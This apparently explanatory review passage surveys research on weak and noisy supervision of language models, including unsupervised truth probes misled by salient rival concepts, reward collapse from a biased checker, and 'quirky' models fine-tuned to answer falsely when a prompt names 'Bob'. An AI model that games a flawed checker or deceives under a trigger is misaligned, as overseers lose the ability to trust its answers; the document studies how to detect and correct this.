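If a model mainly needs to use its existing habits more consistently, a few problems with correct answers might be enough. Wang and colleagues showed in 2025 that RLVR on a single problem can produce a substantial gain. In Shao and colleagues' comparison, this single-problem training added 26.0 points.

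One problem can produce thousands of rewards, because the model keeps writing new answers to it. But those rewards depend only on the model's answers and the answer key, so together they can't contain more information than the key does. If the answer is a whole number below 1,000, the key contains at most 10 bits. The choice of problem can add more information, and Wang and colleagues chose theirs deliberately. The gain was only 4.6 points larger than the gain from rewards assigned by coin toss, so most of it probably didn't depend on knowing the right answer.

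In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) instead drew eight problems at random from a range of difficulties. They used only problems that the model solved in some but not all of 16 attempts. The table shows the results for mathematics up to the point where the reward on the training problems levelled off.

| Model | Updates before the reward levelled off | Gain on MATH-500 by then, in points |
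|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 55 | 10.8 |

At those points, models training on 2,048 problems were doing about equally well on the mathematics tests. Llama soon got nearly all eight training problems right but improved less on new ones, which suggests that it was memorising the training problems. Rahman and colleagues conclude that models generalise when their training reward rises slowly over a long period. The results for the two Qwen models only partly fit this conclusion. The model whose reward levelled off sooner gained more on MATH-500, but the maths-trained model gained more on a harder competition test and on science questions.

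Llama's answers were more diverse than Qwen's, so a lack of variety doesn't explain the failures. The models differed in how often their written reasoning supported the final answer, as judged by another language model. Among correct answers to mathematics problems, Llama's reasoning did so much less often than Qwen's. Variety predicted success only when Rahman and colleagues excluded answers with unsound reasoning.

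They then tried to give Llama the prior it lacked. They trained the 3-billion-parameter base model on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then on worked reasoning for 43,500 problems. After both stages, the model could learn from eight problems, from answer keys that were mostly wrong, or from its own majority vote. Replacing the worked reasoning with final solutions to the same problems removed most of the benefit. This shows that the prior matters and that training can change it. The result is weaker evidence that sound reasoning caused the benefit, because worked examples also change the length and style of a model's answers.

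### Rewards that are wrong part of the time

Rahman and colleagues also replaced some of the correct answers in the answer key with the model's own most common wrong answer. With up to 30% of the key wrong, most models did about as well as with a clean key. Qwen still improved on mathematics and science when 70% was wrong, but Llama got worse once at least 50% was wrong. Qwen also got worse from that point on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data.

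An answer key that is 70% wrong can still reward correct answers more often than wrong ones, because a wrong answer earns a reward only when it matches a false entry in the key. Suppose one in five of the model's wrong answers matches the false entry. Correct answers then earn a reward 30% of the time and wrong answers 14% of the time. By contrast, a supervisor who marked 70% of answers the wrong way round would reward wrong answers more often, at 70% compared with 30% for correct ones.

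For True or False judgements, Gupta and Joshi's survey gives a simple measure of the remaining signal:

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers rewarded) − (share of correct answers rejected).

In theory, a model improves at a rate proportional to J when J is positive, drifts when J is zero and gets worse when J is negative. If the supervisor is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, J is twice its edge over chance. At 55% accuracy, J is 0.1, so the average push towards correct answers is a tenth as strong as with a perfect checker. Averaging out the noise then takes roughly 100 times as many judged answers.

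In the closest test to this, reported by Gupta and Joshi, Lv and colleagues reversed all the rewards on a random 40% of questions, leaving an edge of 0.10. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when no rewards were reversed. With 50% reversed, Qwen learned nothing. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, although J was still 0.4, so the formula leaves out something about the model.

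Errors that follow a pattern can do far more damage. In another experiment in the survey, a checker that wrongly rewarded answers containing "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%.

Replacing the checker with a reward based on the model's own outputs worked no better for most models. In Rahman and colleagues' tests, rewarding the majority answer helped only the maths-trained Qwen models, and rewarding confidence eventually made every model collapse. With majority voting, a model can get the full reward by always giving the same answer, even if it is wrong.

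### A coin can't choose between two concepts

Random rewards may strengthen whichever habit the model already favours, such as writing code or skipping steps. But Mao and colleagues' proof implies that training on them would have the same range of outcomes whether the supervisor meant to reward reasoning that is correct throughout or reasoning that arrives at the right number.

The correct rewards in most of these experiments couldn't separate the two concepts either, because they check only the final number. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the goal is valid reasoning, rewarding a right answer with flawed steps is an error. A perfect final-answer checker rewards sound and flawed solutions equally often when both reach the right number. A supervisor who reads the steps and judges them with 55% accuracy would provide a weak signal that the perfect checker doesn't, by rewarding 55% of the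 sound solutions and 45% of the flawed ones.

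## What goes wrong when the model's prior favours a different concept?

Labels that are barely better than chance can settle the choice between two concepts if the model has no strong preference and the supervisor's errors are random. Often one of these conditions fails. The model's prior may give almost no weight to the concept the supervisor wants, or the model may apply a more salient rival by default. The supervisor's errors may also match the labels a rival concept would give. More labels help if the wanted concept only lacks prior weight, and enough of them can overcome a salient rival, but they do harm if the errors match the rival's labels.

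### A preference the model has no reason to guess

Wen and colleagues designed a task on which ICM, their method of searching for labels that the model can predict from one another, was bound to fail. They imagined someone who loves poems about the sun. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems, kept the pairs in which exactly one poem contained the word "sun", and counted that poem as the better one. The prompt asked only which poem was better, and ICM with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did no better than random guessing.

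The model can tell whether a poem mentions the sun, but it has no reason to interpret "better" that way. Labels based on mentions of the sun would satisfy ICM's criteria quite well, since they never mark both poems in a pair as better and are easy to predict once a few of them show the pattern. But so would labels based on many other preferences, and nothing in the prompt indicates this one.

Near-chance labels could fix this if their errors were random. If "mentions the sun" had a prior weight of one in a million, finding it would take about 20 bits, or very roughly 2,770 labels with 55% accuracy. About 25 golden labels would probably be enough too, and writing a sentence that states the preference would take less work than collecting either set of labels.

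### A rival that stands out more

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* argues that methods without labels find whatever feature is most prominent in a model's activations, which may or may not be knowledge. The argument begins with CCS, which trains a probe to give confident, opposite answers to a statement and its negation. Take any property h that sorts questions into two groups, 0 and 1, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Let the probe output

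p⁺ = h(q) and p⁻ = 1 − h(q).

The two outputs always add up to one, so the consistency term is zero. One of them is always zero, so the confidence term is zero too. This probe has the lowest possible loss, yet it only detects h. The paper also proves that, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, any probe can be turned into a probe that sorts the questions in any other way, without changing its loss. The proofs show that such probes exist, but not that training finds them. Which probe training finds depends on the model, the prompt and the optimiser, which together act as the prior.

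To see what training does find, the experimenters gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from 2022, film reviews with either "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end of each prompt. Every unsupervised method's accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%. Two simple methods, one of which follows the direction of greatest variation in the activations, sorted the reviews by the added word instead. CCS's results depended on its random starting point, and many of its 50 runs detected the word perfectly.

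A more realistic distraction was the opinion of a character called Alice, which the experimenters also assigned at random. The methods predicted her opinion and largely ignored the review. The prompt strongly encouraged this, though, by stating that everyone agrees with Alice and copies her answers. The paper also acknowledges that the probes may have detected only whether the word for Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt.

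In another test, the prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic but didn't include her opinion on the question being asked. She was always correct except on texts about companies, which she mislabelled because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave the wrong answers Alice would give on new texts about companies. The other unsupervised methods mostly stayed accurate.

The paper doubts that stricter consistency rules would exclude such rivals, because a capable model can simulate other people's beliefs, and those beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own. It also questions whether a model has so few features that behave like truth that a user could list them and pick the right one, since predicting internet text rewards a model for tracking what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Shrivastava and colleagues similarly worry that their own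 simple methods may fail where people hold consistent, salient beliefs that are wrong.

Labels can pick out the right concept even when it has many rivals. If a model could simulate 1,000 sets of beliefs and favoured none of them, it would take only about 10 bits of label information to pick out its own beliefs. In the experiments with Banana, Shed and Alice, probes trained on correct labels worked well throughout. The difficulty for a near-chance supervisor is that the prior may favour the rival by far more than 10 bits, and nobody has measured how strongly it does so in a real model.

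### The prompt names one concept and the model applies another

Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on the base model Llama 3.1 8B. Some prompted the model with no labels, random labels or its own predictions as labels. Others trained probes with no labels or with labels from a much easier task. When training left a probe's polarity undetermined, they used golden labels to choose the better polarity, which gave these methods slightly more help than a real user could.

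The experiment used pairs of solutions to the same arithmetic problem, one correct and one wrong, and gave one of the two at random an irrelevant feature. To test *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with someone's stated view, the prompt said that a professor had given one of the two answers. Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. When the chosen solution instead had extra punctuation, most stayed within 5 points of their usual accuracy, and when it was in the past or future tense, most stayed within 2. All of these features were equally uninformative, so the different losses roughly indicate how salient each one is to the model.

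The methods did worse when the rival concept was already part of the data. Each statement in LIAR, a collection of political statements from a fact-checking website, has a label for factual correctness and an unrelated one for political stance. Every method mostly predicted political stance when the prompt was about whether a statement was left-wing, as intended. But when the prompt was about factual correctness, all except one kind of ensemble still agreed more with the political labels than with the factual ones.

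The results were similar for Civil Comments, a set of comments from news sites. Canavan and colleagues asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, in data where some comments were toxic. Every method except bootstrapping, including the ensembles that had worked on LIAR, produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as they matched sexual explicitness, or better. Bootstrapping had failed on LIAR.

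These results make it risky to assume that a clear question puts most of the model's prior on the intended concept, because the prompts named the concept in plain English. On the arithmetic task, a model asked "is this solution correct?" might likewise judge the solution by its length or how confident it sounds. Canavan and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning or training on weak labels, so we don't know how many near-chance labels it would take to overcome the prior on political stance.

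### Imbalanced data and questions without an answer

When nearly all training examples belong to one class, the most prominent difference between them may have little to do with the wanted concept. The main test of this used sequences of ten computer commands. Malicious sequences downloaded and ran dummy malware, and safe ones were ordinary attempts at the same kinds of task. Unsupervised methods did badly after training on almost entirely safe sequences.

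They weren't very good even with balanced data. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the work, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) attribute this partly to salient features such as length. The way they selected the data created another possible rival concept, because a weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones.

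A different problem arises when some questions have no right answer. The experimenters mixed arithmetic solutions with political opinions, such as a claim about how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would give extreme scores to the solutions, high if correct and low if wrong, and middling scores to the opinions. They measured this by

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²],

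where G and P are the scores on arithmetic and politics, Var is their variance and μ their average. The measure is close to 100% if all the political scores sit together near the arithmetic average, and 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution.

No unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 60%, even though some ranked a correct solution above a wrong one more than 80% of the time. CCS partly learned to tell arithmetic from politics. Bootstrapping classified all the politically liberal answers as correct. The model's scores therefore did not show when it had moved from a question with an answer to a matter of opinion. A supervisor who labels such questions by personal taste would make this worse, because those labels contain a pattern that the model can easily pick up.

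### Labels that lean towards the rival

Suppose that the supervisor of the arithmetic task tends to mark long solutions correct. The labels match the truth 55% of the time and the rival concept "long" 60% of the time. Length and correctness are unrelated, so the two concepts disagree on half of the solutions. The model's prior favours the truth over "long" by 20 bits, or about a million to one. The model assumes that the labels are 60% accurate and that errors are random.

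Under that assumption, each label that matches a concept multiplies its odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, which is 0.585 bits. The rival matches 5 more labels in every 100 than the truth does, so the truth loses on average

0.05 × 0.585 ≈ 0.029 bits per label,

and its lead is gone after 20/0.029, or about 680 labels.

| Labels | Average lead of the truth, in bits | Chance that the truth is still ahead |
|---|---|---|
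| 0 | 20 | 100% |
| 300 | 11 | 94% |
| 680 | 0 | 50% |
| 1,000 | −9 | 24% |
| 2,560 | −55 | 0.4% |

After training on all 2,560 labels, the model is almost certain to judge solutions by their length, and its accuracy falls from 100% with no labels to 50%.

The model's assumption about label quality only affects how fast this happens. If it assumed the correct accuracy of 55%, each match would count for half as much and the truth would lead until about 1,380 labels. Treating the labels as less reliable protects a good prior for longer but also slows the correction of a bad one.

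*Early stopping*, which ends training before the model fits its labels too closely, can't do better than using no labels in the example above. It can help if the labels also count against a wrong concept that the model initially prefers to the truth. Suppose a third concept, unrelated to both the labels and the truth, starts 5 bits ahead of the truth. The labels match it only half the time, so the truth overtakes it after about 170 labels and leads until about 680. Stopping between those two points gives the right concept, while stopping earlier or later usually doesn't.

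A user can't easily find that window, because its start and end depend on the prior and on how closely the supervisor's errors match the rival concept, and the user knows neither. Users normally decide when to stop by watching accuracy on held-out labels, but if those labels come from the same supervisor, accuracy on them keeps rising as the model moves towards the rival. If the model favours the rival over the true concept from the start, there may be no window. Early stopping works better against random errors, which a network tends to memorise late because they follow no simple pattern.

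Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, analyse a related failure in weak-to-strong training. In their example, the task is to distinguish cows from camels when most cows stand in pastures and most camels in deserts. A weak teacher learns from labelled photos, a share η_ℓ of which have unusual backgrounds. It then labels a new set in which that share is η_u, and the student trains on those labels. In their model, which uses linear regression on pretrained features, the student always beats the teacher given enough labels if the two shares are equal. If the shares differ, the student can fail to beat the teacher even with unlimited labels, and its advantage tends to shrink as (η_u − η_ℓ)² grows.

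Liu and colleagues note that early stopping or some other restraint on training can be necessary to keep a student from fitting its teacher's noise. They say that adding one common restraint, a penalty on large weights, doesn't change their main conclusions about misleading backgrounds. Their remedy is to retrain the student on the examples it is most confident about after the first round, which produced consistent gains on image tasks across ten teacher-student pairs when the two shares were far apart. This relies on the student being confident for the right reasons, so it probably wouldn't help the arithmetic model after 2,560 labels, because by then that model is confident about length.

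### Which repairs have helped

Canavan and colleagues hoped that a group of probes would include at least one that had found the right concept. They combined 128 or 256 probes in two ways. In *consensus weighting*, each probe votes with or against the group, depending on whether it agrees with the current majority on more than half of the examples. The other method gives more weight to probes that do better on an easy labelled task. Only combining probes that follow the main directions of variation avoided political stance on LIAR, but this approach failed on Civil Comments and was overconfident about political opinions. A majority vote is useful when the probes make different mistakes, but a salient rival concept tends to cause many of them to make the same ones.

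Adding easy labelled examples, which were statements about which of two numbers is larger, had similarly mixed results. A probe trained only on these, using the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, ranked a safe sequence of commands above a malicious one 87% of the time, the best result by far after imbalanced training. With the 8-billion-parameter model it reached 67%, less than the 75% that CCS could reach with balanced data. On LIAR, neither a probe trained only on easy labels nor one trained on easy labels and the CCS loss together avoided the rival concept, political stance. Number comparisons can indicate that the task is about truth, but they have no political stance, so they can't indicate that stance is irrelevant.

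Labeling examples where the intended concept and its rival predict different labels addresses the problem directly. In *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) train a model on a small starting set, label the examples where its predictions are least certain, and train it again. In one dataset, Waterbirds, 95% of the training photos show water birds on water or land birds on land, so a model could learn the background instead of the bird. The table compares this way of choosing examples with random selection.

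| Dataset | Task | Gain in accuracy, in points | Labels needed for the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Water bird or land bird | 11 | 5 times fewer |
| iWildCam | Species in wildlife photos | 9 | 1.8 times fewer |
| Treeperson | Whether a photo includes a person | 2 | 1.6 times fewer |
| Amazon | Star rating of a review | 1 | 1.3 times fewer |

On Waterbirds, the model selected photos with mismatched birds and backgrounds for labelling much more often than chance, and its accuracy on those photos rose by 25 points. Image models without pretraining gained nothing from selecting their own examples and sometimes did worse. A model apparently needs to represent both the bird and the background before it can detect a conflict between them. The method also relies on the model being uncertain about the mismatched photos, so it may miss them if the competing concept is so salient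 that the model is confident and wrong.

Tamkin and colleagues used the datasets' own labels, which are far better than a near-chance supervisor's. In the example with long solutions, concentrating the supervisor's labels on the conflicts would erase the truth's 20-bit lead after about 340 labels instead of 680, because the supervisor is right on only 45% of those solutions, compared with 65% of the others.

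The labels on the conflicts therefore have to come from someone more reliable, but only a few are necessary. After 2,560 biased labels, the rival leads by about 55 bits. Each label from an expert with 95% accuracy and random errors moves the odds back by about 3.8 bits, so about 15 labels would make the two concepts equally likely again. The model has to give these labels more weight than the supervisor's. With equal weight, each would be worth only about half a bit, and it would take more than 100 to close the gap.

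The easiest fix is to describe the task more clearly, if the model follows the description. In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) used sentences such as "The duck is in the canyon", where the right answer could depend on either the animal or the location. The prompt gave two labelled examples that fitted both rules, and the instruction either named the relevant feature or withheld it. Without the feature's name, people and many models scored about 50%. But on one task, where the rule was whether the sentence contained a negation, people scored perfectly without being told the rule. This suggests that people, too, can find one possible rule much more salient than another.

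When the instruction named the feature, people were perfect on all but one task. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which had learned from human feedback, came close. The base model davinci did poorly, despite having 175 billion parameters. With up to 20 labelled examples instead of a clear instruction, text-davinci-002 did better than people, but every model did worse than an ideal Bayesian learner.

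Fine-tuning davinci on 272 ambiguous prompts from four of the tasks raised it to text-davinci-002's level on the other two. Similar prompts without ambiguity didn't help, so the model had learned to use examples to choose between possible rules. Nguyen and colleagues found that newer models that reason before answering can make much better use of descriptions. The models that ignored the prompt on LIAR were base models that answered immediately, so their results don't show whether a reasoning model would make the same mistake.

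### Why these failures can go unnoticed

In the example with long solutions, a user might set aside 1,000 of the supervisor's labels to test the trained model. A model that judged correctness perfectly would agree with about 550 of them, and one that judged length would agree with about 600. Each count has a standard deviation of about 16, so the test would usually favour the wrong model, and a larger test would favour it more reliably. During training, the user would see agreement with the supervisor rise from 55% to 60% while accuracy fell from 100% to 50%.

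A model that judges length instead of the intended concept can still pass checks for consistency and confidence. Agreement between methods isn't much reassurance either. According to *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, CCS and the simpler method based on variation agreed with each other more often than their accuracies alone would predict, so they may well make the same mistakes.

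Canavan and colleagues point out that people most want unsupervised methods where they have no golden labels to test them against. Their example is a system that looks for AI models breaking the law in ways humans wouldn't notice. If the method detects some other feature, the user may find out only after a serious failure. Good scores on arithmetic don't rule this out, because that benchmark has no concept that competes strongly with truth unless someone adds one.

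A user can deliberately add a rival concept by inserting a random word or an invented opinion into each prompt, then check whether the model's labels follow it. This test shows whether the method is easy to distract, and it needs no golden labels because the user knows what they inserted. It doesn't reveal rival concepts that nobody thought to test.

A small set of trusted labels is a more direct check, but it also depends on which examples are chosen. If the two concepts disagree on one solution in twenty, a random sample of 20 trusted labels has a 36% chance of missing every disagreement. A user can look for examples where the concepts are likely to disagree by training several models with different prompts or starting points and comparing their answers. This reveals a rival concept only if at least one of the models has learned it and another has not.

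### Recovering the truth from models trained to give wrong answers

The "quirky" models of Mallen and colleagues show that training a model on a rival concept needn't erase the intended one. The team fine-tuned eight base models on 12 tasks to give wrong answers to "Bob" prompts, as described earlier, and correct answers to "Alice" prompts. The wrong answers followed plausible rules. For texts such as film reviews, the "Bob" answers depended on whether the text contained any of 2,000 listed positive words. For questions about whether one sentence implied or contradicted another, they depended on words such as "not" and "never".

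A probe trained only on "Alice" prompts could learn to detect either the correct answer or the answer the model was about to give, because the two were the same on those prompts. On "Bob" prompts, where they differed, probes on the middle layers mostly still detected the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes switched to the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well as the best layer's probe on the kind of prompt used in training.

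In the hardest test, probes were trained on the easiest quarter of "Alice" questions and applied to the hardest quarter of "Bob" questions. The best probe recovered 75% of the difference between untruthful and truthful behaviour, compared with 89% when difficulty didn't change. So a supervisor who can label only easy questions correctly may be able to find the intended concept on hard ones, even when the model's output follows a rival concept.

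Unlabelled data was no substitute for that. CCS recovered 54% of the difference when it trained on easy "Alice" questions, but only 15% when it trained on all questions, including the "Bob" ones. Mallen and colleagues conclude that training without labels gave CCS no advantage. On one model, varying the wording of the prompts cut CCS's score from 67% to about zero, while the best supervised probe fell only from 87% to 83%.

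They also trained a detector to recognise when a model might not be telling the truth. It learned what the probes' outputs across all layers looked like on easy "Alice" questions, then flagged unusual patterns. The best versions scored a hard "Bob" question as more unusual than a hard "Alice" question about 95% of the time. Such a detector could catch some otherwise unnoticed failures without training on examples of failure.

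Training strongly encouraged these models to keep both concepts, though, because it rewarded the truth under one name and the rival under the other. Training only on a biased supervisor's labels would not do this. The probes also used up to 4,000 correctly labelled examples. A near-chance supervisor could supply something similar only if their accuracy was uneven and they knew where it was high. For example, a supervisor who is right on 70% of the easiest quarter and guesses on the rest is 55% accurate overall. Using only the labels on the easy quarter would keep all the information about correctness and discard three quarters of the labels that could reflect a preference for long solutions.
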